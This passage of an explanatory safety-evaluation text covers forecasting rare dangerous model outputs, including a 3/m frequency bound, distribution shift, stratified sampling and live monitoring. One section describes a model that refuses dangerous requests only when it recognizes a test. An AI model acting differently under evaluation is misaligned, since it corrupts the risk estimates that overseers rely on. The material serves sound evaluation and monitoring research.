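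Training can also shrink the forecast error by bunching the scores together, without making the tail straighter. With the stricter system prompt, training with the mask reduced the 0.6-billion-parameter model's squared error by a factor of 185 in one set of runs. After the researchers rescaled the trained scores to remove the effect of bunching, the error was about five times larger than before training. Training did reduce the error on the original scale, but by this measure the reduction came from compressing the tail.

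A gentler version, minimal-change training, replaces the mask with a penalty that lets scores return to their original values but not rise above them freely. It also limits how much the spread of the highest scores can change. This training reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. Most of these gains remained after the correction for bunching, and the WildChat models still answered normally.

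The WildChat runs used k = 50 because even a perfectly straight tail gives noisy forecasts when k is small. If training had made the tails exactly straight without changing their spread, the squared error would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.7 at k = 10, compared with 4 to 9 at k = 50 and 22 to 31 at k = 200. A developer who plans to train for a predictable tail therefore needs an evaluation set big enough to allow a larger k.

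Every check used kinds of dangerous prompts that were also in training. The held-out passwords were new, but the attack families were the same. A developer could get more independent evidence by having a separate team write new kinds of attacks and using them only to test the final forecast.

### A bound without a tail model

The rule for a clean test also applies to hidden failure modes. If a mode never appears among m random queries, its frequency is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. A mode absent from 1,000 queries could therefore still appear up to about 3,000 times in a deployment of a million queries.

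In general, the bound allows up to 3n/m cases, or 3R. For the gridworld, that is 60 dangerous layouts, while the actual average is three. The bound is loose because it covers every frequency at which the evaluation could plausibly have missed the failure, but it doesn't depend on k or on any assumption about the tail.

The bound covers one mode at a time. Many modes could each be rarer than 3/m and still add up to a larger share of queries. A developer can cover them together by choosing a score cutoff in advance. If no evaluation query exceeds the cutoff, fewer than about 3/m of all queries do, whatever modes they belong to. Reducing this limit to one query per deployment would require an evaluation three times as large as the deployment. The extrapolated forecast is far more precise only because it assumes that the unseen scores continue the pattern of the observed ones.

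### Changed queries and recognized tests

Even this bound requires the evaluation queries to come from the deployment distribution. If a mode has frequency ε₁ in the evaluation and ε₂ in deployment, it is hidden with probability

(1 − ε₁)^m × [1 − (1 − ε₂)^n]

When ε₁ is zero, as it would be for an attack invented after the evaluation, no number of evaluation queries can reveal the mode.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a shift of this kind by drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error of the original model's forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of 57 to a factor of about 5,000. Forecastability training reduced the squared error to 0.455, but only because its training sets had the same shift, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work under a shift that nobody anticipated.

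They also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by common measures of average difference but have very different extremes. In their construction, only a 2/n share of deployment queries moves to much higher scores. The average difference shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the one-in-n score can be higher by any chosen amount. So a developer who finds that the evaluation resembles real traffic on average has learned little about the worst queries.

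A limit on how much the tail can change is more useful. If high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries. In the forecast worked by hand, this raises the probability for a million queries from 0.80 to 0.91. Someone still has to justify the factor of ten, and no finite factor covers a kind of query that the evaluation distribution excludes.

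A model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes a similar problem, even if the test and deployment queries are the same. If the model refuses dangerous requests only when it recognizes an evaluation, all the measured elicitation probabilities will be too low. Neither a different k nor the 3/m bound can correct them, because both assume that a query has the same risk in testing and deployment.

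The collapsed WildChat models are a simple 2026 example of behavior that varied with where researchers measured it. The models looked almost unchanged at the start of their reasoning but were badly damaged at the start of their answers, even though they had not detected a test. An evaluation should therefore use the same system prompts, tools and reasoning settings as the deployment. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, may also make a test harder to recognize, though the model may still notice.

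### Stratified sampling and live monitoring

In stratified sampling, the developer divides queries into kinds, such as languages, topics or types of attack, and samples each kind separately. Suppose messages with long strings of random characters make up one query in 20,000. A random sample of 1,000 queries would probably contain none, but the developer can deliberately score 100 of them. A deployment of a million queries contains about 50 such messages, fewer than the developer scored, so the forecast for this kind requires no extrapolation. If none of the 100 exceeds a dangerous cutoff, the 3/m rule gives an upper bound on the risk from this kind of about 1.5 queries per million.

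The developer must then either weight the scores by how common each kind is in deployment or fit each kind separately. Pooling the scores without weights would make the rare kind look far more common than it is. Separate fits leave fewer scores for each tail. With 1,000 queries divided equally among 50 kinds, each kind has 20 scores, and a fit with k = 10 would use half of them. Stratification also covers only the kinds the developer thought to include.

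Live monitoring can find failure modes that nobody anticipated, because it examines real queries and answers. It also covers models that behave differently in tests, provided they don't recognize the monitoring. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and the developer inspects a random 1% of them. A failure mode that accounts for one query in 20,000 appears among the inspected queries about once every two days. The chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after six days, when the model has already received about 300 such queries.

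The figure of 300 doesn't depend on how rare the failure mode is. When the developer inspects a small share s of the traffic, about 3/s cases occur before the chance of seeing one reaches 95%. A rarer mode takes longer to produce that many cases. An automatic monitor that checks every answer could catch the first case, if it recognizes the failure. If a single answer could cause the harm, the monitor has to block that answer before the user receives it.
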